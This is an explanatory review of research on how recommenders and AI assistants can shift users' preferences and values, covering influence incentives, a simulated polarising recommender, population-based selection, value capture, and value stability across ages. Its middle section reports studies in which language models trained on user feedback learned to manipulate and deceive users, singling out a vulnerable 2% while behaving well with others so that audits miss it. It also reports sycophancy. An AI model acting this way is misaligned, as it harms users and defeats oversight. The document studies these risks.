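A user's cognitive state, θ, includes her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. It can change when she becomes tired or misinformed, even if her values stay the same. Carroll and colleagues define it this broadly because methods that learn rewards from behaviour cannot cleanly separate what a person prefers from what she believes or feels at the time.

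With several possible judges, someone has to decide whose scores to add up. One option is the real-time reward objective, which scores every step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₍H₋₁₎(s₍H₋₁₎, a₍H₋₁₎, s_H)

The optimisation horizon, H, is how far into the future the system counts rewards when it chooses an action. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders based on reinforcement learning implicitly maximise the sum of these rewards, since each click comes from the user as she is at the time. This objective, called real-time reward, is one of eight that they compare, all of which have serious drawbacks.

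By one definition, a policy influences a person if her cognitive states evolve differently under it than they would under a policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences her. The comparison resembles the one that defines an induced preference shift. It is hard to apply to a feed because a feed has to show something, and neither a random order nor a chronological one is an obvious equivalent of doing nothing.

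### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. By his original preferences, each step is worth −100 if the system shows him conspiracy theories and +10 if it does nothing. By his altered preferences, the values are +100 and −100.

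The first showing scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, and each later showing scores +100 because the altered Bob judges it. Over H steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories scores a total of −100 + 100 × (H − 1), and one that does nothing scores 10 × H.

| Horizon | Always influence | Do nothing | Always influence, with every step judged by the original Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
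| 1 | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −300 |
| 5 | 300 | 50 | −500 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 | −1,000 |

Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone at any horizon longer than two steps. The values in the last column get steadily worse, but they don't affect the choice, because the objective doesn't include the original Bob's preferences after the first step.

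The particular numbers affect only how long the horizon H must be before influence earns more total reward than leaving the person alone. Suppose the first act of influence gives a reward of −c, each later one gives g, and leaving the person alone gives n per step. If g is larger than n, influence earns more once H is greater than (c + g) / (g − n). If Bob's first reaction were ten times as bad, at −1,000, influence would still earn more at a horizon of 13. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, then at some sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy makes the change.

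A defender of the real-time objective might reply that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, the original Bob should have scored it far below −100 and made the penalty grow with the number of steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues answer that the altered Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could escalate forever. A recommender has no such escalation and counts clicks before and after the change equally, whatever either version of the person would say about the other.

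The example leaves open whether the change is good. Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to a personal-training assistant that nudges a tired woman off the couch, which she dislikes at first but welcomes once she has energy. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so a system that maximises real-time reward treats them alike.

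The example also doesn't describe value drift, because Bob reverts as soon as the system stops, and value drift has to last after the system has gone. The incentive can work through a change that lasts only while the system keeps renewing it.

### A simulated recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy on its own. They use the term "user tampering" for when a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect the user's hidden interests and could raise its reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering only if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

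Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user had a separate probability of clicking on each kind of post. A "strong left" user, for example, clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on each of the others with probability 0.1. They also built in one effect, loosely based on research into polarisation on social media. When a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, or a right-wing user saw a left-wing one, the user's probability of clicking on their own side's posts rose, up to a maximum of 0.75.

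The recommender earned one point per click. It learned by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Future rewards were multiplied by a discount factor of 0.999 for each step of delay, so a click 30 steps away still counted for about 97% of an immediate one. The recommender had no access to the users' click probabilities, only to how many posts of each kind it had shown a user and how many of them the user had clicked.

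With left-wing users, the system learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the run it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the run it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the user was now much keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom the built-in effect did not influence, it followed their initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were not in its training.

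The middle phase can increase total clicks by making the user more likely to click on later posts. Suppose, for illustration, that each opposing post multiplies the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. Over 30 recommendations, showing her only left-wing posts brings 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing posts first brings only 0.7 clicks from those posts, but it raises her probability of clicking on left-wing posts to the maximum of 0.75. The remaining 23 left-wing posts then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. With only five recommendations, even one opposing post would lower the total from 2.0 to about 1.9.

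The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use an incentive to influence users that nobody specified. It does not show that people polarise in this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that they do. The simulated users also could not leave when their feeds filled up with posts they disliked. If they could have, the system would have lost more engagement during the middle phase.

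The gain from tampering was also modest. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, because the algorithm kept settling on the tampering strategy when they retrained it, even though a safer one would have done about as well. But the comparison policy's random phase also included some opposing posts, so part of its reward may have come from polarised users.

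Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, but all that changed in these users was their click probabilities.

### Shorter and longer horizons

If long horizons make influencing users worthwhile for a system, an obvious remedy is to shorten the horizons. Carroll and colleagues find that this helps in two ways. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system trained over fewer steps cannot discover them. Other kinds are possible within a short horizon, but the horizon ends before the reward gained makes up for the reward lost, as with Bob at one or two steps.

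However, optimising over a short horizon can leave out the later harms of influence. Clickbait, for example, attracts a click now but damages the user's trust later. A system that counts only the next click will favour it, but one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They warn that a longer horizon might also reward other strategies, such as encouraging addictive use.

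Both effects can occur in a single case. In one constructed example, influencing a person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps. It then earns 9 points, then 8, then 7 and so on, much as people's enthusiasm for something new wears off. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step.

| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
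| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

The system has an incentive to influence the user only when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps. Extending the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, and extending it further to 20 would remove it.

A short horizon also doesn't help someone who has already changed. A system that counts only one step would not change the original Bob, but if he had become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, because that scores +100 and stopping scores −100.

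Removing an incentive to change people does not necessarily prevent the change, because the simple feedback loop can shift a viewer's tastes even when the app predicts only her next response.

### How selection can restore a long-run incentive

A designer may also believe a system is short-sighted when its training as a whole is not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they will later receive. A recommender can do this by changing what its users like, or by driving some users away so that those who remain are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and "revealed" if the learner would pursue it given enough capacity and training. A learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the task is too hard to learn.

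One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays each round against its own previous move, so its reward depends on both its current move and the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers a program's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained their programs to maximise only the present reward, so the programs should have defected every time, and ordinary learners nearly always did.

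Adding population-based training changed the results. This method trains many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better and so were copied more often. Selection therefore favoured giving up immediate reward for later reward, even though no individual program was trained to do this.

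Even without this outer layer of selection, making a program short-sighted sometimes failed to stop it from cooperating. In three of five runs, a Q-learning program that gave no weight to the future kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it was mostly cooperating again when it received the benefit of having cooperated before. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from the previous move.

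Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article always increased her type's interest in the article's topic, and user types that liked what they saw came back more often. The recommenders' only objective was to predict clicks accurately. Over 20 trials, population-based training made them more accurate. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker ones could not exploit the incentive.

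Some shift would have happened anyway, because the researchers built it into the simulation. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the stated goal stays the same.

### Do deployed recommenders do this?

Critics can object that most deployed recommenders do not plan. LinkedIn's and X's systems, as described in 2026, rank posts by predicted responses, and Russell's argument does not apply directly to systems like these.

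Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's work on longer horizons and a 2023 paper on using reinforcement learning to increase user retention in a short-video recommender of "billion scale". Retention is a long-run target because it measures how often people come back. These examples, from 2018 to 2023, show that companies have rewarded systems for long-run engagement, but not whether those systems gained any of it by changing users.

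A company can also select for long-run effects without giving any model a long horizon. Platforms compare versions of their software in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one version or the other. Suppose two versions of the video app both predict only the next response, but one happens to show more clips about discipline. After two months, more of its users are opening the app every day, partly because they have taken up training. The company keeps that version and uses it as the baseline for the next test. The change in users helped that version win, even though nobody chose to change them and neither model planned to.

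Choosing between versions of a system with an A/B test resembles the selection step in population-based training, although Krueger and colleagues' experiments did not involve A/B tests. A company usually compares a few versions, whereas population-based training may run through many rounds of selection. For an A/B test to reward changing users, it must run long enough for their changed preferences to affect the outcome, and each user must stay with the same version throughout. If the company reshuffled its users every day, the benefit of changing someone would often go to a different version. A week-long test that counts clicks would mostly favour immediate appeal. The risk is greater in tests that follow the same people for months and choose the winner by retention.

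To show that a deployed recommender exploits tampering, in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, someone would have to compare it with the system the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect preferences. Only a company with the training data could attempt this, and it would need a good model of how its users change. Carroll and colleagues say it is an open question whether current real-world recommenders based on reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

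Outsiders could look in real systems for the pattern seen in the simulation, where the recommender gave up clicks for a while and got more afterwards. But recommenders also show people items they are unlikely to click without trying to change them, for example to find out what a new user enjoys or to keep a feed varied, and this can raise later engagement too. A system that doesn't show the pattern could still be changing its users, since some influence increases clicks immediately.

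A company or a government could also set out to change users. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr says the work is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening or that it is possible with current methods. This danger also differs from the one in Russell's argument, where the designer wants only clicks.

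### Training assistants on users' ratings

With AI assistants, the incentive can arise without a long horizon, because people usually rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have affected their judgement. If the system in the conspiracy example acted only once and Bob rated the result afterwards, influence would score higher, with +100 from the altered Bob compared with +10 from the original Bob for inaction.

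Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training of language models on human feedback resembles this case, since people compare the models' answers after seeing them. Without special precautions, the training may reward a model for winning people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient information. They cite sycophancy, the documented tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, as behaviour that fits this account. Sycophancy is weaker evidence of lasting change, since a flattered user may give a high rating without otherwise changing.

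*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports an early experiment that tested the incentive. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users in settings modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

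This is stronger evidence than the argument about Bob, because the models learned the behaviour. But as in the polarisation study, the researchers supplied the vulnerable users, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would respond the same way. Another limitation is that a thumbs-up measures approval of an answer, and a deceived user may approve because she believes something false, without any change in what she likes or values.

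This targeting can make changes in users hard to detect. If an assistant raised a score by one point in the vulnerable 2% of users and did not affect anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.02 points. A check of 100 conversations, each with a different randomly chosen user, would have about a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users.

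## What happens to values when a system makes the choices

An assistant that makes someone's everyday decisions could change what that person values even if its training gives it no reward for doing so. Suppose Owen lets an assistant plan his meals, spending and free time for five years. It orders the groceries, moves money into savings each month and fills his weekends with things it predicts he will enjoy. He can overrule it but rarely does.

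Owen may come to value what the assistant has him do. He may also miss experiences that would have given him new values. He may start to care more about the figures the assistant tracks than about what they stand for, or the assistant may keep him to priorities he would otherwise have left behind. Studies of people give some support to the ideas that acting changes values and that people adopt measures as goals. The case for missed experiences rests mainly on argument, and the case that an assistant can keep people to old priorities rests on a simulation.

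Assistants that can run much of a household are too new for anyone to have followed their users for several years. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a month-long experiment on daily conversations with an AI, but the experiment did not look at people handing decisions over to an AI.

### Coming to value what one does

After a year with the assistant, Owen eats mostly vegetarian food and saves a fifth of his pay. Psychologists have two main explanations of why he might come to care more about animals or about thrift. According to self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes partly by observing their behaviour, so Owen may notice how much he saves and conclude that he is a careful person. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when they act against their attitudes, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing those attitudes.

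Most of the experiments are about choosing. In the usual design, participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For about fifty years researchers took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) demonstrates this problem with a simulation.

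Suppose Owen usually likes a curry at 7.4 out of 10 and a stew at 6.6, but his mood on the day leads him to rate both at 7. If he has to choose, he will probably pick the curry. When he rates both again in a different mood, the curry will probably score higher, because he liked it more all along. Researchers who compare his ratings from before and after the choice would mistake this for a change in his preference, when the choice revealed a preference that his first ratings didn't show.

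To correct for this problem, researchers can have a comparison group choose only after both sets of ratings, so that any shift in that group must be an artefact. They can also have people choose between options they cannot see, so that the choice reveals nothing about their preferences. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with such corrections and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) later combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no evidence of publication bias. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, but by less than psychologists used to think.

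It is less clear how long the change lasts. One study found that changed ratings of holiday destinations persisted for about three years. Izuma and Murayama doubt this result because the comparison choices were made three years after the others, and because the study did not report a significant difference between the two conditions at the end.

In a blind-choice experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people came to like destinations more when they believed they had picked them, but not when a computer had picked them. If the same holds when people delegate choices to an assistant, Owen would not like lentils more simply because the assistant selected them.

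However, people may need very little involvement in a choice to come to like what was chosen. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, told 20 people to pick the face they preferred from a pair flashed on a screen for a hundredth of a second. The program then displayed two different faces and marked one as the person's choice. People's liking for the marked faces rose, even in a further experiment where participants had learned that the choices were random. It did not rise when the task was to pick the less preferred face or the rounder one. If Owen approves each week's menu with a tap, he may come to regard it as his own choice.

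Carrying out an action may also change people's attitudes, whoever chose it. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write short essays. Some argued against their own view after a reminder that they were free to refuse, some argued against it on instruction, and some wrote on a neutral subject. Attitudes differed significantly between those who argued against their own view and those who wrote the neutral essay, but the reminder made no significant difference, contrary to dissonance theory. People may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which eating a planned meal does not require.

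These experiments measured likings and attitudes, but Vecchione, Döring and colleagues (2015) studied values directly in *Reciprocal relations across time between basic values and value-expressive behaviors*. They surveyed 310 Italian sixth-graders, with an average age of nearly 11, in December, March and June of one school year. The children filled in a more simply worded version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and reported how often in the past three weeks, when they had the chance, they had done things such as lending their belongings, obeying rules or working for the best grades.

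The analysis tested whether behaviour at one survey helped predict the child's values at the next, after accounting for the child's earlier values. It also tested whether values helped predict later behaviour, after accounting for earlier behaviour. A coefficient of zero would mean that one did not help predict the other at all.

| Value group | Behaviour → later values, Dec–Mar | Behaviour → later values, Mar–Jun | Values → later behaviour, Dec–Mar | Values → later behaviour, Mar–Jun |
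|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Conservation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.15 | 0.02* | 0.19 | 0.05* |
| Openness to change | 0.09* | 0.05* | 0.15 | −0.01* |

*Not statistically significant.

If two children cared equally about others in December but one helped friends more often, that child would tend to care more about others in March. The link from values to behaviour was generally stronger than the link from behaviour to values, which was not significant for openness to change.

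The study did not assign behaviour at random, so something else, such as a new friend, may have changed both a child's behaviour and values. The children also reported their own values and behaviour. The larger difficulty for Owen is that the experiments with adults measured preferences and attitudes, and the study that measured values was of children, whose values are less settled.

### Missing the experiences that create new values

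Suppose the assistant predicts that Owen would rate a film 7 and a pottery class 5, since he has never shown any interest in pottery. It books the film and makes a similar choice every weekend. Now suppose one unfamiliar activity in ten would come to matter a great deal to him. If he tried a new one each month, his chance of finding at least one that matters to him within a year would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Each of the assistant's bookings looks sensible, but if it always books the activity with the highest predicted rating, his chance is close to zero.

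People often discover what they value by living with it for a while. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) recalls that for two decades he thought of exercise as covering miles on a treadmill to burn calories. He then found that long-distance running calmed him and that rock climbing was a kind of puzzle. At first he tried to climb ever harder routes, but this made him miserable. So he started to look for elegant routes that he could climb with control, and he enjoyed those.

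Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out goals and learn from how life feels while they pursue them. Interest and enjoyment are signs that a goal suits them, and boredom is a sign that it does not. A person cannot get this feedback from an activity that never appears on his calendar.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's related argument that some experiences change people so much they cannot judge beforehand what those experiences would be worth to them. An assistant that predicts Owen's enjoyment from his past choices has the same difficulty.

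One experience Owen may lose is making the decisions himself. Kanwal and Tran cite John Dewey's view that people form provisional goals as they act and adjust them to what happens, rather than settling them beforehand. If Owen stood in a shop with enough money for a new coat or a present for his sister, but not both, he would have to consider how much each mattered to him. The assistant makes such choices when it draws up the monthly budget, and he may never notice that there was one to make.

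These effects are avoidable. Many people fall into narrow routines without an assistant, and an assistant could just as easily book something unfamiliar every month. The effect depends on whether the assistant chooses options only for predicted enjoyment or also to help the user discover new things.

No one has directly tested the argument with people who delegate. In the Italian study, inventing decorations or watching adventure films did not significantly predict valuing openness later. That result concerns whether new experiences make people value novelty, and it does not rule out changes in other values. A pottery class might lead Owen to value craftsmanship or the company of his classmates.

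### Caring about the score

The assistant also needs a measure of how well it is doing. Owen asked it to help him eat properly, live within his means and get some rest. It tracks his protein, savings rate and hours of sleep, and shows him a weekly score. After two years, he turns down a friend's birthday dinner because it would lower that week's score.

Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when three conditions hold:

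1. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Something in the person's surroundings, often an institution, presents a simplified version of a value, such as a number.
3. The simplified version, without any adjustment, comes to dominate the person's reasoning in that part of life.

Nguyen gives the example of a couple who went on holiday with one of his relatives. The couple skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their fitness trackers' daily target.

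Using a measure does not have to lead to capture. If Owen asked himself every few months whether he felt healthier and less worried about money, and changed the targets when the answer was no, he would still be guided by his own values. Nguyen suspects that many cases of capture start with this sort of controlled use, and that people later forget what the measure was for.

Capture can also leave a person's description of his values unchanged, which Nguyen calls "application capture". Owen might still say that health, security and friendship matter to him, but he now decides whether a week was healthy by checking the score. A values questionnaire would probably miss this, since it measures how important a goal is to a person, not how he judges whether he has reached it.

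Nguyen objects that measures designed for large numbers of people fit individuals badly. A company needs figures that a device can record and that mean the same thing for every customer. It cannot easily count the pleasure of a long dinner, so a score that replaces Owen's idea of a good week leaves such pleasures out. Owen might accept this willingly, and Nguyen does not claim that this is always wrong. He compares adopting such a score to buying clothes off the rack, which is convenient but gives a worse fit.

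There is evidence that something like this happens to people, though it comes from rankings rather than assistants. Nguyen cites the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after the magazine *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools with different missions, such as corporate practice or social activism, and often had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterward, most seemed to want just the highest-ranked school that would take them.

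This evidence is hard to interpret because employers also pay attention to the rankings, so an applicant who follows them may only want a good job. The United Nations' Human Development Index avoids some of that difficulty, because governments became very keen to rise in it even though no concrete reward depended on their position. But this case involves governments rather than individuals, and a high rank may still bring prestige.

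Nora Ammann, a researcher who builds on Nguyen's work, explains why people might not notice that their values have been captured. People's values guide their attention. A precise measure defines more sharply what counts, so people pay less attention to everything else. Their first attempt to say what they value is usually incomplete, so they need to notice what it left out and revise it. Ammann borrows the term "error metabolism" for this ability. If Owen no longer notices how an evening with friends affects him, he has less reason to question a score that ignores friendship.

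Ammann argues that AI could strengthen this effect because it pursues explicit criteria more thoroughly than people do, and in more areas of life. A manager reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the job needs something the advertisement did not mention. A program that filters applications by the advertised criteria would reject that candidate before the manager saw the application. Likewise, Owen might have discovered while shopping that he cared about supporting the local baker, but the assistant compares only price and nutrition.

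This part of the case is an argument about how attention works, supported by examples but no experiment. Ammann accepts that explicit measures are often useful and need not always narrow attention, and that AI might help people refine their values. One could also object that Owen's basic values have not changed and he has only become worse at pursuing them. That may well be true of application capture, but he would still be living by a poorer version of his values.

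### Holding a person to earlier values

An assistant could also influence Owen by relying on old records. It has five years of them, and his circumstances may have changed since many were made. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated this problem with 1,000 pairs of users and assistants.

In the simulation, a list of 60 numbers represents each user's values, and each assistant has its own estimate of that list. A further list represents the "environment", meaning the values that would serve the user best under present conditions. The environment drifts slowly and sometimes jumps. At every step the assistant updates its model of the user by a moving average:

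new model = (1 − λ) × old model + λ × user's current values

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. With the default of 0.1, the latest observation makes up a tenth of the new model, and older observations gradually count for less. The user's values change as well:

new values = old values + α × (model − old values) + w × (environment − old values) + social influence + small random changes

The parameter w sets how quickly the user adapts to the environment (0.05 by default), and α sets how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its model of the user (0.1 by default). Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" but note that it can also be seen as a kind of influence. They assume this pull rather than estimate it from data, reasoning that someone who relies on a consistent and convincing assistant will drift towards its model of them.

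Suppose one of the numbers measures how much Owen values time with family over his career. It starts at 0, and so does the assistant's estimate of it. Then he has a child, and the value that would suit his new life is 1. If we leave out social influence and random changes, his value after one step is 0 + 0.1 × (0 − 0) + 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05. The assistant's estimate is still 0 because it has averaged in only his old value. At the next step, the assistant pulls his value back slightly, to 0.05 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.05) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.0925. Without the pull, it would have reached 0.0975. The difference grows over the following steps.

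| Steps after the child is born | Owen without the pull | Owen with the pull | Assistant's model of Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Owen needs 45 steps to reach 0.9 without the pull and 98 with it. If α were 0.5, he would need 286. If the assistant also learned faster, with λ at 0.5 too, he would need only 93. In the full simulations, recovery from sudden changes in the environment also took longer with a stronger pull, and by far the longest when a strong pull came from a slowly updating model.

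When the environment keeps moving at a steady speed, the user never catches up. Tomašev and colleagues derive how far behind he remains:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × speed of the environment

With the default settings, the lag is 40 times the distance the environment moves in one step, compared with 20 times without any pull.

The gap between the user and the assistant's model, by contrast, does not depend on α under steady drift. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people decide whether to use an assistant by how well it matches their present values, so people may keep using one that is holding them back, which the paper calls a "trust trap". Ten steps after the birth, Owen's value is 0.70 short of the one that would suit his life but only 0.18 away from the assistant's model. The formula for use gives an 86% chance that he relies on the assistant. Flattery could make the gap between him and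 the model seem even smaller.

The effect could also spread from individuals to society. In one extension of the model, the environment partly follows the population's average values, much as laws and institutions do. Users who change slowly then slow the environment too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as quickly as people adapt to them, the default pull reduces the speed of change from one-half of what outside forces alone would produce to one-third.

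Whether this amounts to permanent "value lock-in" is less certain. In one 150-step run, a population with α at 0.5 seemed stuck after a large shock at step 30. Under the simplified equations used for Owen, such users would still be moving when the run ended, with about 37% of the distance left. The run may therefore show a very slow recovery rather than permanent lock-in.

The model's assumptions also make it almost inevitable that the assistant looks harmful. The assistant has no advantage in skill, and the model doesn't count any time it saves, so any pull away from the environment can only do harm. The model also assumes that people would do well to follow every change in the environment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that a strong link to earlier values might then protect people. For Owen, the same pull that slows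 his adjustment to fatherhood might help him resist a passing enthusiasm for gambling. The related worry about "reward lock-in" raises the question of which of these effects is objectionable.

As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the pull and raising the learning rate whenever a user's values don't fit the environment. In their simulation, weakening the pull alone was not enough, because the outdated model drew the user back once the pull returned. A real assistant also couldn't directly measure how far Owen's values are from the ones that would suit him.

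### What delegation frees people to do

Handing over decisions can also help people live by the values they already have. If a system takes over the planning, shopping and bill paying that used to take Owen six hours a week, he can spend that time coaching his niece's football team. And if people come to value what they do, coaching may make helping others more important to him.

An assistant may also help him keep to his own plans. Kanwal and Tran describe how people often intend to pass up a smaller reward for a larger, later one while both are distant, then take the smaller one when it becomes available. An assistant can move money into savings on payday, before he is tempted to spend it. Nguyen concedes a similar point, that people often adopt fitness trackers and language apps because they want the extra motivation.

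People seem to distinguish between tasks they want to hand over and those they want to keep. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, in areas including the household, travel, health and money. People were more willing to automate tasks involving communication and travel than those involving physical or mental health. They were more willing when they expected to save money, and less willing when they feared that automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say.

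The survey recorded what people say they would delegate but did not track the consequences of delegating. Some earlier research that Wheeler and colleagues cite suggests that delegation has drawbacks even when the result is good. People who published text written by AI felt less ownership of it, and young professionals felt less accomplished when ChatGPT took the challenge out of their work.

To choose well, people also need to know in advance which tasks will matter to them. Owen gave up cooking because it was a chore, and he may have been right. But he decided that before he had a child to cook with, and the assistant's records from that time would support leaving things as they are. Keeping the final say would not fully solve the problem, because he can approve a menu every week without finding out whether he would have liked to cook.

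## Why adults' values resist change more than children's

The Italian sixth-graders whose behaviour predicted their later values were about eleven. Owen is an adult, and five years with an assistant would probably change his values less than his niece's. Surveys that follow people over time partly support this. Values become more stable between childhood and early adulthood, but they keep changing slowly for decades afterwards. It is less clear why adults are more stable, which matters for recommenders because a feed could weaken some of the possible causes but not others.

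### Stability from age seven to middle age

*Middle childhood development in personal values* (Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky, 2023) measured the values of 298 children four times at yearly intervals, starting at an average age of seven years and three months. Rank-order stability rose as the children got older and fell as the gap between surveys grew. *Value Development from Middle Childhood to Early Adulthood* (Döring, Daniel and Knafo-Noam, 2015) describes a separate study that also found stability rising between the ages of seven and eleven.

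Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Correlations for individual values over the three years ranged from .30, for choosing one's own actions, to .56, for keeping to rules. The order of each student's priorities was more stable, with an average correlation of .66, but part of that figure reflects an order that most teenagers share. The correlation was .45 for the priorities that set each student apart from the rest.

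Adults mostly score higher than children on value stability. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people in their twenties over eight years. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) measured 864 Americans on eight scales of self-interest and concern for others, including materialism and duty to family. These scales differ from Schwartz's but measure some of the same values.

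| People | Age | Time between surveys | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students | 15 to 18 | 3 years | .30 to .56 |
| Young adults | 20 to 28 | 4 years | .69, then .77 (averages) |
| American adults | 18 to 63 | 1 year | .69 to .82 |
| American adults | 18 to 63 | 3 years | .54 to .75 |

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) describes the value priorities of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 as "highly stable" over three years. The exception was women's conservation values, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) describes the stability in the same New Zealand study as moderate, so these descriptions are not much of a guide to how stable the values were.

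The rows of the table are not strictly comparable either. The high-school students' questionnaire covered Schwartz's nineteen narrow values and the young adults' covered his ten broader ones, and narrow values are usually measured with fewer questions, which makes their scores noisier. Comparisons within one study are safer. The average for people in their twenties rose from .69 to .77 as they got older. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations for the same four groups of values at several ages in a survey of the general German population. The four correlations average .45 between the ages of about 21 and 23 and .64 between 42 and 46, even though the second gap is twice as long and longer gaps normally lower the correlation.

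After people's twenties, the stability of their values increases less regularly. Thalmayer and colleagues split their sample by decade of age, from the twenties to the fifties. Stability differed between the age groups on five of the eight scales, but it rose with each decade on only a few. Smallenbroek and colleagues followed a second German group from age 28 to 46, and the average correlation started at .61 and ended at .57.

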